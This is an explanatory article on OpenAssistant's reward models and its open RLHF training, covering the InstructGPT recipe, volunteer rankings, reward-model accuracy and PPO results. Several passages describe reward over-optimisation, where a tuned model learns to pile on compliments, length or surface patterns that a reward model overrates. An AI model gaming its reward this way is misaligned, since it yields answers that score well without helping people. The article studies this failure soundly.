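# OpenAssistant's reward models and its attempts at open RLHF training

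## Background: the project and the training recipe it tried to reproduce

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that tried to build an open alternative to ChatGPT and to publish all of its training data, code and models. LAION, a German non-profit best known for its large public image datasets, organised the work. According to The Decoder, the project started in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* names four founders: Yannic Kilcher, who runs a popular YouTube channel on machine learning; Andreas Köpf, the technical lead; Christoph Schuhmann, the organisational lead and a founder of LAION; and Huu Nguyen of Ontocord.

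The team released its first dataset and models on 15 April 2023, and Kilcher announced the project's end in a video on 24 October that year. According to Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Kilcher considered it a success that other teams were training on the data, but admitted that the team could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderating contributions. In reply to JuliaBonita's complaint on the project's issue tracker, *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a team member wrote that the founders had other jobs and too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over. The official closing statement, in LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reads "This project has concluded." Below it, LAION lists what anyone could still download, including the reward models and the models that the team had tuned with reinforcement learning.

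Those two items were the unusual part. OpenAI had publicly described its training method but had not released the human judgments behind it. An outsider could rewrite the code from the description but would need people to supply the judgments. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) complained in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, the project's research paper, that such feedback data is expensive to create and "often remains proprietary", which left research on the method to a few well-funded laboratories. Most of the open datasets of the time held instructions that researchers had generated by querying existing language models. Vicuna, another open chatbot, used questions from real people, but language models had written the answers. Such data can teach a model to imitate an assistant, but it lacks the record of which of two answers a person prefers that is needed to train a reward model.

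Stanley (2023), a member of the team, presented the volunteers' rankings as data others could use to train reward models, and pointed to one that the project had already trained and released under a permissive licence. Kilcher (2023) argued more broadly in the announcement, *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, that the future of AI development depends on good datasets and models being public.

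### The three steps of InstructGPT

The recipe came from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The process had three steps, and about 40 contractors provided the human feedback.

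In an invented example, a user asks why bread goes stale. Reply A explains that the starch in the loaf slowly crystallises, which makes the crumb firm, and that a few minutes in a warm oven will soften it again. Reply B says that bread goes stale because it gets old, then digresses into the history of baking.

The first step is **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**. A contractor writes a good answer to the question, like reply A. Training then raises the probability the model assigns to each word of that answer, given the question and the preceding words. From many such demonstrations, the model learns to imitate the contractors. OpenAI's set covered about 13,000 prompts. SFT trains the model only on answers to copy. It doesn't use reply B, so the model doesn't learn that B is worse than A, or by how much.

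**The reward model** supplies that comparison. The SFT model now writes several replies to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Say that A and B are two of these samples and that the contractor puts A first. A reward model takes in the whole conversation and outputs a single number for the last reply. OpenAI built its reward model out of an SFT model by removing the final layer, the one that predicts words, and training the network to produce a score instead. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

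loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, which gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A and a loss of 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push harder to correct them. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a single score has no meaning until someone fixes a zero. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

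Each ranking produces several such pairs. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, which gave six to 36 pairs per ranking, and the rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred reply the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and got 69.6%. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

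**Reinforcement learning** is the third step. The model receives a prompt with no human answer attached and writes a reply, which the reward model scores. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the model slightly, so that high-scoring replies, such as answer A to the bread question, become more likely and low-scoring ones, such as B, become less likely. No person reads these replies, so the step can run over many prompts (31,000 in OpenAI's case). The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although in this step the human feedback comes indirectly, through the reward model.

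That is also where it can go wrong. A reward model is an imperfect copy of people's judgment, and PPO will find the imperfections. If contractors happened to favour replies that opened with a compliment, the model might learn to pile on compliments, and its scores would rise while its answers got no better. This is over-optimisation. OpenAI's guard against it was a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is a deduction from the reward that grows as the tuned model's word probabilities move away from those of the SFT model:

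reward = r(reply) − β × log [ P_tuned(reply) / P_SFT(reply) ]

The two P terms are the probabilities that the tuned model and the SFT model give to the same reply, and β sets how heavily the difference is penalized. In an example with β at 0.02, a plain, good answer about bread scores 2.0 with the reward model. The logarithm is 10, so the tuned model is about 22,000 times as likely as the SFT model to write exactly that answer. The ratio is this large because small shifts in probability multiply over a hundred words. The deduction is 0.2 and the reward 1.8. A gushing answer scores 3.0, but the SFT model would almost never have written it, and the logarithm is 100. The deduction is 2.0 and the reward 1.0. The plain answer therefore gets the higher reward, but the gushing one would have if β were zero.

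After the third step, OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to an SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, and to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. RLHF also lowered scores on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the PPO stage.

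They also noted that the second and third steps can be repeated by having contractors rank replies from the newest model, training a new reward model on those rankings, and running PPO again. In practice, most of their comparisons came from SFT models, and some came from models already tuned with PPO. Either way, the reward model learned from the kind of text it would later score.

### The OASST1 dataset

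In place of the contractors, OpenAssistant used volunteers, and anyone on the internet could log in and contribute. The resulting dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. Most messages are in English or Spanish, and a small number of very active people wrote a large share of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues count 8,576 of the messages as synthetic; people submitted the rest.

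The messages form conversation trees. A volunteer in the role of the user, whom the project calls the prompter, writes the opening message, which is the root. Other volunteers, playing the assistant, each write a reply to it, and each reply starts its own branch. If the root is the question about stale bread, replies A and B start two such branches. Another volunteer, acting as the prompter, might reply to A by asking whether freezing the loaf would help, and further volunteers would answer that. The path from the root to any message is a thread, which reads as an ordinary conversation.

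Volunteers saw the conversation so far with two or more assistant replies to its last message, and dragged the replies into order from best to worst. Several people ranked each set, and the project merged their orderings into one. The published data records each ranked reply's position among the replies to the same message, so the ranks don't show how replies to different messages compare. One conversation tree can hold several rankings, one for each prompter message with more than one reply.

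OASST1 has 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of them contain only an opening prompt, because writing prompts was the most popular task and the project used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. The 10,968 complete trees contain 92,365 messages, a little over eight each, and Kilcher and colleagues recommend using only these trees for most purposes.

### The rankings the project planned and the rankings it used

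The founders meant to copy OpenAI closely. A slide in OpenAssistant's *Vision & Roadmap* reads "We follow InstructGPT". They aimed to collect about 50,000 demonstrations and hoped to have a usable assistant in January 2023. The README, the introductory page of the project's code repository, describes InstructGPT's three steps in more detail (the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces it in full). In the second step, the team would sample several completions, or model-generated replies, for each collected prompt. Volunteers would rank each set from best to worst, with several independent votes per set to guard against careless or malicious users, and the team would train a reward model on the rankings. After reinforcement learning, the team would repeat the process from the second step with the new model.

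The OASST1 volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers rather than samples from a model. In its developer guide, LAION describes the second step as ranking the answers "created by different humans in the previous step", and mentions samples from the SFT model only as a possible future addition.

The change seems to have come early. OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, a set of slides dated 4 January 2023, gives volunteers three main tasks, which are to write the next message of a conversation, label a message, and rank replies. In its example of ranking, a chess learner asks for the best move, and the candidate replies are a question about the state of the game, the move "e4" with no explanation, and an answer that starts with "It depends". Nothing in the slides involves sampling from a model. However, the README still had its original wording after the project had closed.

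Kilcher and colleagues say they made this choice for convenience. They were already collecting rankings of the volunteers' replies to control quality, filter spam and pick out the best parts of the dataset, so they could use the same rankings for reward models without extra work. Timing probably helped too, since people could start ranking each other's replies before the project had a tuned model to sample from. But the choice left the project without on-policy preference data, meaning comparisons of replies written by the model being trained, and Kilcher and colleagues later suspected that this had weakened their RLHF models.

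The rankings were also shorter than OpenAI's. Kilcher and colleagues list collection settings that allowed at most two replies to any message, though they add that the settings varied over the months. Ranking two replies produces one pair, while OpenAI's contractors produced at least six pairs from every prompt they ranked.

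## Building the reward models from rankings

The volunteers who ranked replies worked from written guidelines, which Kilcher and colleagues reprint in full. Rankers had to read every reply and decide which one best met the user's request, with factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost". They were to rank a reply lower if it lacked a needed warning, if errors or poor formatting made it hard to read, or if padding obscured the information. A reply that admitted not knowing the answer was to rank below a correct reply and above a wrong one. Rankers also had to set aside their personal beliefs and ignore length.

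For the question about stale bread, these rules put reply A, which explains the starch, above the rambling reply B. If a third reply blamed invisible mould and a fourth said "I don't know", the fourth would rank above the third.

Longer replies may have ranked higher despite the rule on length. Volunteers who wrote replies saw a progress bar under the text field meant to encourage longer messages, and the more careful writers may have produced replies that were both longer and better. Rankers could then follow the rule exactly and still put the longer reply first most of the time, and a reward model trained on their rankings could learn to favour length itself.

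Rankers could also mark all the replies in a set as factually incorrect. The ranking alone can't show this, because the less bad of two wrong answers still comes first.

### Merging several rankings into one

People often disagree about which reply is better, so the project needed a rule for merging several volunteers' orderings. Kilcher and colleagues treated the replies as candidates in an election and used ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For every pair of replies, the method counts how many volunteers preferred each one. It then accepts the results one at a time, starting with the largest majority, and skips any result that contradicts those already accepted.

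Contradictions can arise even when every ranker is consistent. Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies. Four choose the order A, B, C; three choose B, C, A; and two choose C, A, B. Six of the nine then prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

| Contest | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 to 2 | accepted first |
| A over B | 6 to 3 | accepted second |
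| C over A | 5 to 4 | skipped |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ordering can respect all three majorities. The majority for C over A is the narrowest, at five of the nine volunteers. The method skips that result because the other two already place A above C, and the final order is A, B, C.

Much of the time, the project can't have needed ranked pairs. The published settings allowed two replies per message and required three rankings, so each set had a single contest, decided by a majority vote among three people. Some sets may have been larger. But with three rankers and three replies, a circle can arise only if every contest ends two to one. There is then no weakest majority to skip, so the order depends on how the software breaks ties.

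Merging the rankings also discards how much the rankers agreed. Three rankers who agree and three who split two to one produce the same order, and the reward model trains on both as if they were equally certain.

### Training on the merged order

Like OpenAI, the project replaced a language model's word-predicting layer, the language-model head, with a linear layer that has a single output. That output is the score, a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state.

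The loss is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking. A set of K ranked replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs:

loss = mean over all pairs of −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Suppose that the merged order is A, B, C and that the model currently gives the three replies scores of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The pairs contribute:

- A over B: the gap is 0.9 and the loss 0.341
- A over C: the gap is 1.7 and the loss 0.168
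- B over C: the gap is 0.8 and the loss 0.371

The mean loss is 0.293. The scores are already in the right order, but the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, so training continues to push the scores apart, most strongly for B and C, the closest pair. If the model gave all three replies the same score, the loss for each pair would be 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A reward model with an average loss above 0.693 does worse, by this measure, than one that scores every reply the same.

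Averaging the loss over the pairs in each ranking keeps rankings with many replies from dominating training. Five replies yield ten pairs, so if the losses were summed instead, a ranking of five replies would carry ten times the weight of a ranking of two.

Nothing in the formula stops the scores from growing, because a wider gap between the two scores always lowers the loss on a correctly ordered pair. Kilcher and colleagues included an optional penalty to keep the scores from growing too large. The size of the scores matters in reinforcement learning because the training code subtracts the KL penalty from them. If the scores are ten times as large, the same KL penalty restrains the model far less.

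### The first models: DeBERTa and ELECTRA

The project's first reward models did not use the volunteers' rankings. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-electra-large-discriminator* (2023) went online in mid-January, less than two weeks after the date on the slides describing the data collection. ELECTRA, from Google, and DeBERTa, from Microsoft, are families of fairly small language models designed to read and classify text rather than write it.

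With no rankings of its own to use, the team trained these models on feedback data that other groups had published. One set held people's choices between answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering. Another held people's choices between summaries, also from OpenAI. The third was a synthetic set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the information page for the first large DeBERTa model, gives the pairwise accuracy of three models on held-out pairs from each set:

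| Held-out pairs | ELECTRA-large | DeBERTa-v3-base | DeBERTa-v3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT answers | 59.30% | 59.07% | 61.13% |
| Summaries | 68.66% | 66.84% | 72.23% |
| Synthetic pairs | 99.85% | 99.85% | 99.94% |

The last row shows near-perfect accuracy, but OpenAssistant warned that the synthetic pairs probably contain some surface pattern that makes the better answer trivial to spot. If every rejected response stopped mid-sentence, for example, a model could score almost perfectly by looking for a final full stop. High accuracy on such a set is not evidence that a model can judge answers. It may even be a bad sign, because a model that has learned to reward full stops will keep rewarding them during reinforcement learning.

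The WebGPT set is the closest of the three to an assistant's work, and there the best model beat guessing by only 11 points. In *Reward Model pretrained on openai/webgpt_comparison*, theblackcat102, the contributor who uploaded the ELECTRA model, reports similarly low accuracies, between 56.21% and 58.75%, for four small models tested on the WebGPT data alone. theblackcat102 blames the models' lack of world knowledge, noting that OpenAI's reward model had six billion parameters. The models also overfitted easily, learning the training pairs without getting better at new ones. Their losses on held-out pairs ranged from 0.67 to 0.71, and two of the four were above 0.693, the loss from giving both answers equal scores. Those two models picked the better answer slightly more often than not, but their confident mistakes raised the loss more than their correct choices lowered it.

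ELECTRA-large was in both experiments. It scored 58.75% on WebGPT answers after training only on WebGPT data, and 59.30% after training on all three datasets. The held-out pairs may have differed, but there is little sign that adding summaries and synthetic pairs much improved its judgment of answers to questions.

### The Pythia models

The reward models that did use volunteer rankings came three months later. The team uploaded two, with 6.9 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, on 11 April 2023, four days before the public release of OASST1, according to the upload histories of OpenAssistant's *oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b-epoch-1* (2023) and *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023). Both start from Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia models generate text, as GPT-3 does, and even the smaller one used here is several times the size of DeBERTa-v3-large.

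The larger reward model did not start from plain Pythia. Its base was a version that Andreas Köpf, the project's technical lead, had already put through extra training, much as OpenAI started its reward model from an SFT model. OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists the data that the team then used to teach it to score replies:

| Source | What counts as the better text | Share of the source used |
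|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant rankings in English, Spanish, German and French | the reply that volunteers ranked higher | all, with 10% held out |
| Anthropic's feedback data | the reply that a paid rater preferred | 10% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | the Reddit comment that users voted higher | all |
| HellaSwag, a test of common sense | the correct ending of a short passage | 50% |
| WebGPT comparisons | the answer that a rater preferred | all, with 5% held out |
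| OpenAI's summary comparisons | the summary that a rater preferred | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of one source, and the sources differ greatly in size, so the percentages don't show how much of the whole mixture came from volunteer rankings. OpenAssistant published no example counts alongside them.

The wider mixture presumably gave the model many more pairs to learn from, but it also means that a high score can reflect what OpenAssistant's volunteers would prefer, what Reddit users would vote for, or which ending makes sense after a given opening. HellaSwag's endings are simply right or wrong, so the dataset doesn't record preferences. Kilcher and colleagues also list it among the benchmarks they used to test their finished assistants.

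One measure of the Pythia reward models is how often they agreed with volunteers on held-out OpenAssistant pairs. The 6.9B model's information page doesn't give this accuracy. The best public evidence is a chart on the online dashboard where OpenAssistant logged its reward-model training, which plots the accuracy of several Pythia runs of both sizes. The chart's axis is marked from 75% to 90%, so the models probably scored somewhere in that range, but the axis doesn't give a figure for any one of them.

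Even the bottom of that range is above the 69.6% that OpenAI reported for its reward model, but this doesn't show that OpenAssistant's reward models were better. OpenAI mostly compared answers that a single model had given to the same prompt, and such answers tend to be similar. Many of OpenAssistant's pairs were probably easier to tell apart because they were written by different people, some of whom put in far more effort than others. The test also used human replies, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model would have to compare replies from a language model, which may differ in subtler or other ways.

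### The training team's draft log

The day after the public release, the training team began a log of its experiments, *Report (draft)*, which it left unfinished. The section on reward models records 321 hours of training on five base models: three sizes of Pythia, a BLOOMZ model with 1.1 billion parameters, and LLaMA 7B with half its layers frozen during training. The team concluded that the base model affected final accuracy more than the usual tuning settings (learning rate, dropout and weight decay) did. It chose Pythia for reinforcement learning as a good balance of accuracy and speed.

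This fits the DeBERTa results, where changing the base model moved accuracy on summaries by more than five points. But the log lists only ten runs for the claim, too few to cover five base models and several settings in a balanced way. The models also differed in size, and LLaMA differed in how much of its network was trainable. The result is a reasonable working rule for a team with limited computing time, but the runs don't isolate which property of a base model makes the difference.

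The team also tried using the reward models to judge its SFT models. The standard measures of an SFT model are its loss on held-out conversations, which is lower when the model assigns the human replies a higher probability, and its accuracy in predicting the words of those replies. This accuracy is unrelated to pairwise accuracy. The team had decided from reading sampled replies that these measures were a poor guide to quality, so it had two reward models, of 6.9 and 1.4 billion parameters, score the samples in place of people.

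It then compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The two reward models largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.88. Surprisingly, the larger one tended to prefer SFT models with higher loss, which were worse at predicting the volunteers' replies. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with loss, compared with 0.26 for the smaller reward model.

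The team's interpretation is plausible, since an assistant can write good replies without using the words a particular volunteer would have used. But the numbers would look the same if the reward models scored replies on something other than quality, such as length or polish. The two models' agreement is weak evidence against this, because they belong to the same model family and probably learned from similar data, so they could easily share the same mistakes. Only human ratings could distinguish between these explanations, and the table of correlations contains none.

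The sample was also tiny, probably eight models, because all six correlations in the table are values that a comparison of exactly eight could produce. If loss and reward score were unrelated, eight models would still give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.62 about one time in ten. The 0.88 correlation between the two reward models is much harder to attribute to chance.

Gaps and a likely error in the write-up are another reason for caution. The team left a note in the log to fill in the two reward models' training data later. The entry on which SFT recipe earned the best reward scores breaks off mid-sentence. The computing time on Nvidia's A100 chips is listed as 9,213 hours for both SFT and the reward models, although SFT took five times as long, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error.

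### Reusing and retraining the models

The project released the Pythia reward models' weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Another 1.4B version, *oasst-rm-2-pythia-1.4b-10000*, is on Köpf's personal account, andreaskoepf. Users have to install OpenAssistant's training code and import one of its modules before loading the Pythia weights, because the team defined its own model type for a Pythia network with a single output, and Hugging Face's Transformers library doesn't recognise it. The DeBERTa model loads with Transformers alone.

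Retraining the models was harder. The README files gave a command that used a configuration named oasst-rm-1-pythia-1b, but a user reported that the configuration file had entries only for models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so the command failed. The 1.4B entry also failed, because the training script required a setting that the reward-model configuration lacked. Adding the missing line let training start, although the person who found this fix didn't know what the setting did.

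Fixing these errors would not necessarily have reproduced the original training. The entries in the configuration file are labeled version 1, while the released models are versions 2 and 2.1. The 1.4B entry also called for an "augmented" version of the volunteer data that is absent from the 6.9B model's list. In July 2023 a user asked on the issue tracker how this version differed from the ordinary data, and in September another user asked for details of the data used to train the 6.9B model. LAION still listed both questions as open after the project ended.

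The code for the earlier models had moved or disappeared by the time people looked for it. In the discussion *Train Code*, robinsongh381 asked how to train one of the DeBERTa models and received a link to a folder in the project's repository. Someone later posted that the link led to a "page not found" error.

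## Running RLHF and comparing it with supervised fine-tuning

For the reinforcement learning step, OpenAssistant used trlX, an open library from the research group CarperAI. trlX takes a language model and any function that gives text a numerical score, and trains the model to write text that scores higher. OpenAssistant used a reward model as this function. One example in CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* uses a function that counts how often the word "cats" appears.

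### The PPO loop

Kilcher and colleagues followed InstructGPT's loop, in which the model writes a reply, the reward model scores it and PPO updates the model. The training code calculates the KL penalty separately for each token (a word or part of a word) in the reply:

penalty = β × log [ P_tuned(token) / P_SFT(token) ]

Over a whole reply, these penalties add up to the single deduction in InstructGPT's formula. Calculating them separately assigns each part of the deduction to the token that caused it. Suppose the tuned model has started to open its answer about stale bread with "Great". If it gives that word a probability of 30% and the SFT model gives it 0.3%, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6, so with β at 0.02 the penalty is 0.092. If the tuned model gives "starch" a probability of 50% and the SFT model gives it 40%, the penalty is only 0.004.

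PPO compares the resulting reward with a predicted one. The prediction comes from the value head, an extra output on the network that is trained for this purpose. PPO then raises the probability of replies that score higher than predicted, lowers it for replies that score lower, and discourages large changes in any one update. The prediction is needed because the reward model trained only on comparisons between replies to the same message, so its scores for different prompts have no common scale.

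toanbku (2023) published the log of a July 2023 run of the project's PPO script, done outside the project on a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. Before training, the one-line reply "The chemical symbol for gold is Au." scored 6.74. An answer of several paragraphs about GLaDOS, a video-game villain, scored 5.75, and an answer about what the assistant would do as US president scored 4.57. These scores don't show that the reward model generally gives short answers higher scores, or that the gold answer was the best of the three, because some questions may draw higher scores than others.

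The run crashed after four of its 640 planned steps, in the part of trlX that adjusts β, the strength of the KL penalty. During training, that code compares the measured KL divergence with a target and changes β in response.

PPO also needs a lot of hardware, because the tuned model, a frozen copy of the SFT model and the reward model must all be in memory. Memo's *RLHF with Open Assistant*, a set of notes by another outside team, recommends eight A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each for a 12B model. One chip runs the reward model, one runs the frozen SFT model, and six do the training. *trlX*, the library's research paper (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), reports that writing the replies takes up to ten times as long as a training pass.

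### The known runs

The best-documented run started from the team's fourth SFT version of Pythia-12B. The team scored its replies with the much smaller 1.4B reward model hosted on Köpf's account, and released the trained Pythia-12B weights from step 2,500.

The team also tuned LLaMA-30B, a larger model from Meta, and posted the weights of a model called RLHF 2 on 8 May 2023, according to the upload history of OpenAssistant's *oasst-rlhf-2-llama-30b-7k-steps-xor* (2023). Judging by its name, the model was trained for 7,000 steps. Meta's licence did not allow the team to distribute LLaMA-based models directly, so it published files that users had to combine with the original LLaMA weights to get the tuned model. A later run, RLHF 3, produced the model in the final version of the research paper.

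OpenAssistant's information page for RLHF 2 has long instructions for this conversion but doesn't name the SFT model that the run started from or the reward model that scored its outputs. Kilcher and colleagues refer only to "the SFT model" and "the RM" when they describe PPO training. If RLHF 3 started from a different SFT model than the one it is compared with in the paper, some of the difference in their results could come from the SFT stage.

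The project had spent little of its training time on reinforcement learning by the first public release. In *Report (draft)*, the training team counted 1,602 hours for SFT, 321 for reward models and 82 for RLHF, or about 4% of the total. The draft's section on RLHF contains only the 82-hour figure. The team last edited the log of hours on 17 April, three weeks before it posted RLHF 2, so the final share was probably higher. But by the time of the LLaMA runs, the SFT recipe had been through many more rounds of trial and error than the PPO recipe.

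### The LLaMA-30B results

Kilcher and colleagues compared RLHF 3 with an SFT model of the same size on four measures:

| Measure | What it tests | SFT | RLHF 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language tasks | seven sets of questions on reading, common sense and school science | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Vicuna Elo | answers to open questions, with a language model as judge | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | a mixed collection of tests that OpenAI released with GPT-4 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
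| HumanEval | writing short programs that work | 0.20 | 0.15 |

RLHF 3 did clearly better on the Elo rating, worse on coding, and about the same on the other two. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

For a gap of 89 points, this comes to 62.5%. The judge would therefore prefer the RLHF model's answer about five times in eight.

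The same results include two SFT versions of Falcon-40B, another open model, trained on different data. For one version, about a third of the examples came from OASST1 and the rest from sources such as Vicuna conversations, coding exercises and school mathematics. The two versions were 139 points apart, which gives the higher-rated one an expected win rate of 69%. So changing the SFT data, without any reinforcement learning, could move the rating by more than the 89 points between the LLaMA models. Falcon is a different base model, so the comparison doesn't show how new SFT data would have affected LLaMA, but it does suggest that an 89-point difference is ordinary on this test.

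The drop in coding is weak evidence of a real difference between the models. HumanEval has 164 problems, so scores of 0.20 and 0.15 correspond to about 33 and 25 solved problems. If the two models' results were independent, equally good models would differ by at least that much roughly one time in four. The gaps on the language tasks and OpenAI Evals are even smaller.

The table reports one trained model per column, with no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary between runs even with the same settings, and Havrilla and colleagues recommend large batches partly to reduce this variation. The table also includes no human ratings. A language model used as a judge may prefer longer or more polished answers, and a reward model may have learned the same preference from its training data. PPO could then raise the Elo rating by making answers longer, whether or not people found them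 more useful.

Uneven results of this kind are common even when RLHF works. InstructGPT scored worse on several public benchmarks, although its human raters strongly preferred it. Havrilla and colleagues used trlX to train helpful assistants with 160 million to 20 billion parameters, and asked people to compare each with an SFT model of the same size. People preferred the PPO model at least 60% of the time at every size, but the benchmark scores hardly changed. On the four language tasks that OpenAssistant also used, the 20B model gained between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. OpenAssistant's gain across its seven tasks was 0.48.

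Such benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning that a model acquires before any fine-tuning, while RLHF uses the reward model to train it to give answers people prefer. An unchanged score on school science questions is therefore weak evidence that the reward model failed. New human comparisons of the SFT and RLHF models would have been a much better test.

### The 48.3% win rate against ChatGPT

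OpenAssistant ran one study with human judges, but it can't show whether RLHF helped because the model tested had no reinforcement learning. The model was Pythia-12B after SFT on OASST1 and Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset. In the April 2023 version of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues reported that it won 48.3% of comparisons with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They described the LLaMA RLHF models as still under development in the same version.

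The survey result is also less precise than it appears. People who found the survey on Discord or social media made 7,042 comparisons without knowing which model wrote which answer. Kilcher and colleagues gave a margin of error of 1.28 percentage points, excluding ties. That margin treats every vote as independent, but the votes covered only about 20 questions, and the results varied widely between them. The OpenAssistant model won 95% of the votes on a question about a summoning ritual and 72% on "How do I build a bomb?", but only 11% on a request for help with some code. Treating the 20 questions listed in the paper as the sample gives a margin of about 12 points. The OpenAssistant model could easily have lost heavily in a survey with more programming questions.

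### Human-written replies as an explanation

Kilcher and colleagues suggested that RLHF did not improve every score because their reward model had learned from rankings of human-written replies, while InstructGPT's had learned from rankings of model-written replies.

The stale-bread question shows how this could cause trouble. A reward model can learn to tell a careful volunteer's reply from a hasty one by signs of effort. During PPO, it has to score two fluent answers of similar length from the same language model. One might advise keeping the loaf in the fridge, which makes bread go stale faster. Few pairs of volunteer replies would have taught the reward model to penalise that error. PPO can also give the language model habits that volunteers rarely had, such as repeating the question or ending every answer with an offer of more help. The reward model has little basis for scoring these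 habits, and if it scores them too highly, PPO will make them more common.

This explanation would account for both the project's high pairwise accuracy and its modest RLHF results. Havrilla and colleagues' best reward model for the assistant task ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, below the range on OpenAssistant's chart, yet PPO training with it produced models that people preferred. Its pairs came from Anthropic's feedback data, in which language models had written the replies. Accuracy on pairs of human replies may be a poor guide to how well a reward model judges replies written by a language model.

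However, those replies were not on-policy, because they came from Anthropic's model and Havrilla and colleagues used them to train Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, a related open model. If OpenAssistant's data was at fault, replies from any reasonably similar language model may have been enough to fix the problem, even if they didn't come from the model being trained. The experiment doesn't settle this, because Havrilla and colleagues never trained a reward model on human-written replies for comparison. Their prompts, base models and PPO settings also differed from OpenAssistant's.

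At least one of OpenAssistant's reward models, the 6.9B model, was trained on plenty of text from language models. Its training mixture included a tenth of the same Anthropic data, along with WebGPT answers and OpenAI's summary comparisons. Kilcher and colleagues' explanation therefore fits the volunteer rankings better than it fits the whole mixture. How much it applies to RLHF 3 depends on which reward model the team used and how much the volunteer rankings contributed to its training.

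In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA argued that preference datasets such as OpenAssistant's need updating as language models improve. Their point about ageing data is broader, but it rests on a similar concern that a reward model is most useful when its training pairs resemble the replies it has to score.

### Other possible causes

A 1.4B reward model may lack the knowledge to judge a 12B model's answers, in which case it can only reward explanations that sound right. But a reward model doesn't have to be as large as the model it trains. Havrilla and colleagues tried reward models of up to 20B parameters and found that the 6B GPT-J was the most accurate. They used it to train every model in their assistant experiment, including the 20B one. GPT-J also belongs to a different model family from Pythia, so the models didn't need to share a base model with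 the reward model to improve, though sharing one might have made the gain larger. The reward model's limited knowledge looks like a greater risk for the Pythia-12B run than it would have been for a LLaMA run with the 6.9B reward model.

OpenAssistant's reward models were trained on too few comparisons. OASST1 contains 69,614 assistant replies, which would form about 35,000 pairs if every prompt had two replies, or about 70,000 if every prompt had three. OpenAI had about 200,000 pairs, from 33,000 ranked prompts with at least six pairs each. OpenAssistant's reward models also trained on only some of the languages in OASST1. In Havrilla and colleagues' tests, each additional 10,000 comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. The outside datasets in OpenAssistant's mixture made up some of the shortfall, but they contained no judgments of the project's own conversations.

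Havrilla and colleagues found PPO sensitive to several choices. They used batches of at least 128 samples and divided the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which keeps a reward model with unusually large scores from outweighing the KL penalty. Training for too long or with too weak a penalty led to heavy over-optimisation, so they stopped training early.

Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* says that as long as reward models agree with people on only 65–75% of held-out pairs, developers can run RLHF for too long, because a rising reward is the main sign of progress they watch during training. OpenAssistant's higher accuracy on volunteer pairs offers little protection against this danger if it doesn't carry over to model-written replies. Developers can check by having people rate checkpoints from several points in the run. If the ratings peak and then fall while the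 reward keeps rising, the run went on too long. The results table has only one checkpoint of RLHF 3, so it can't show whether an earlier one was better.

These causes could easily have acted together. A reward model that is unreliable on machine-written text makes over-optimisation more likely, and a small or poorly trained reward model makes the problem worse. To isolate the effect of human-written replies, the team would have needed two reward models with the same base, the same prompts and the same number of comparisons, one trained on volunteers' replies and the other on replies from its SFT model. It could then have run PPO with each and asked people to compare the results.

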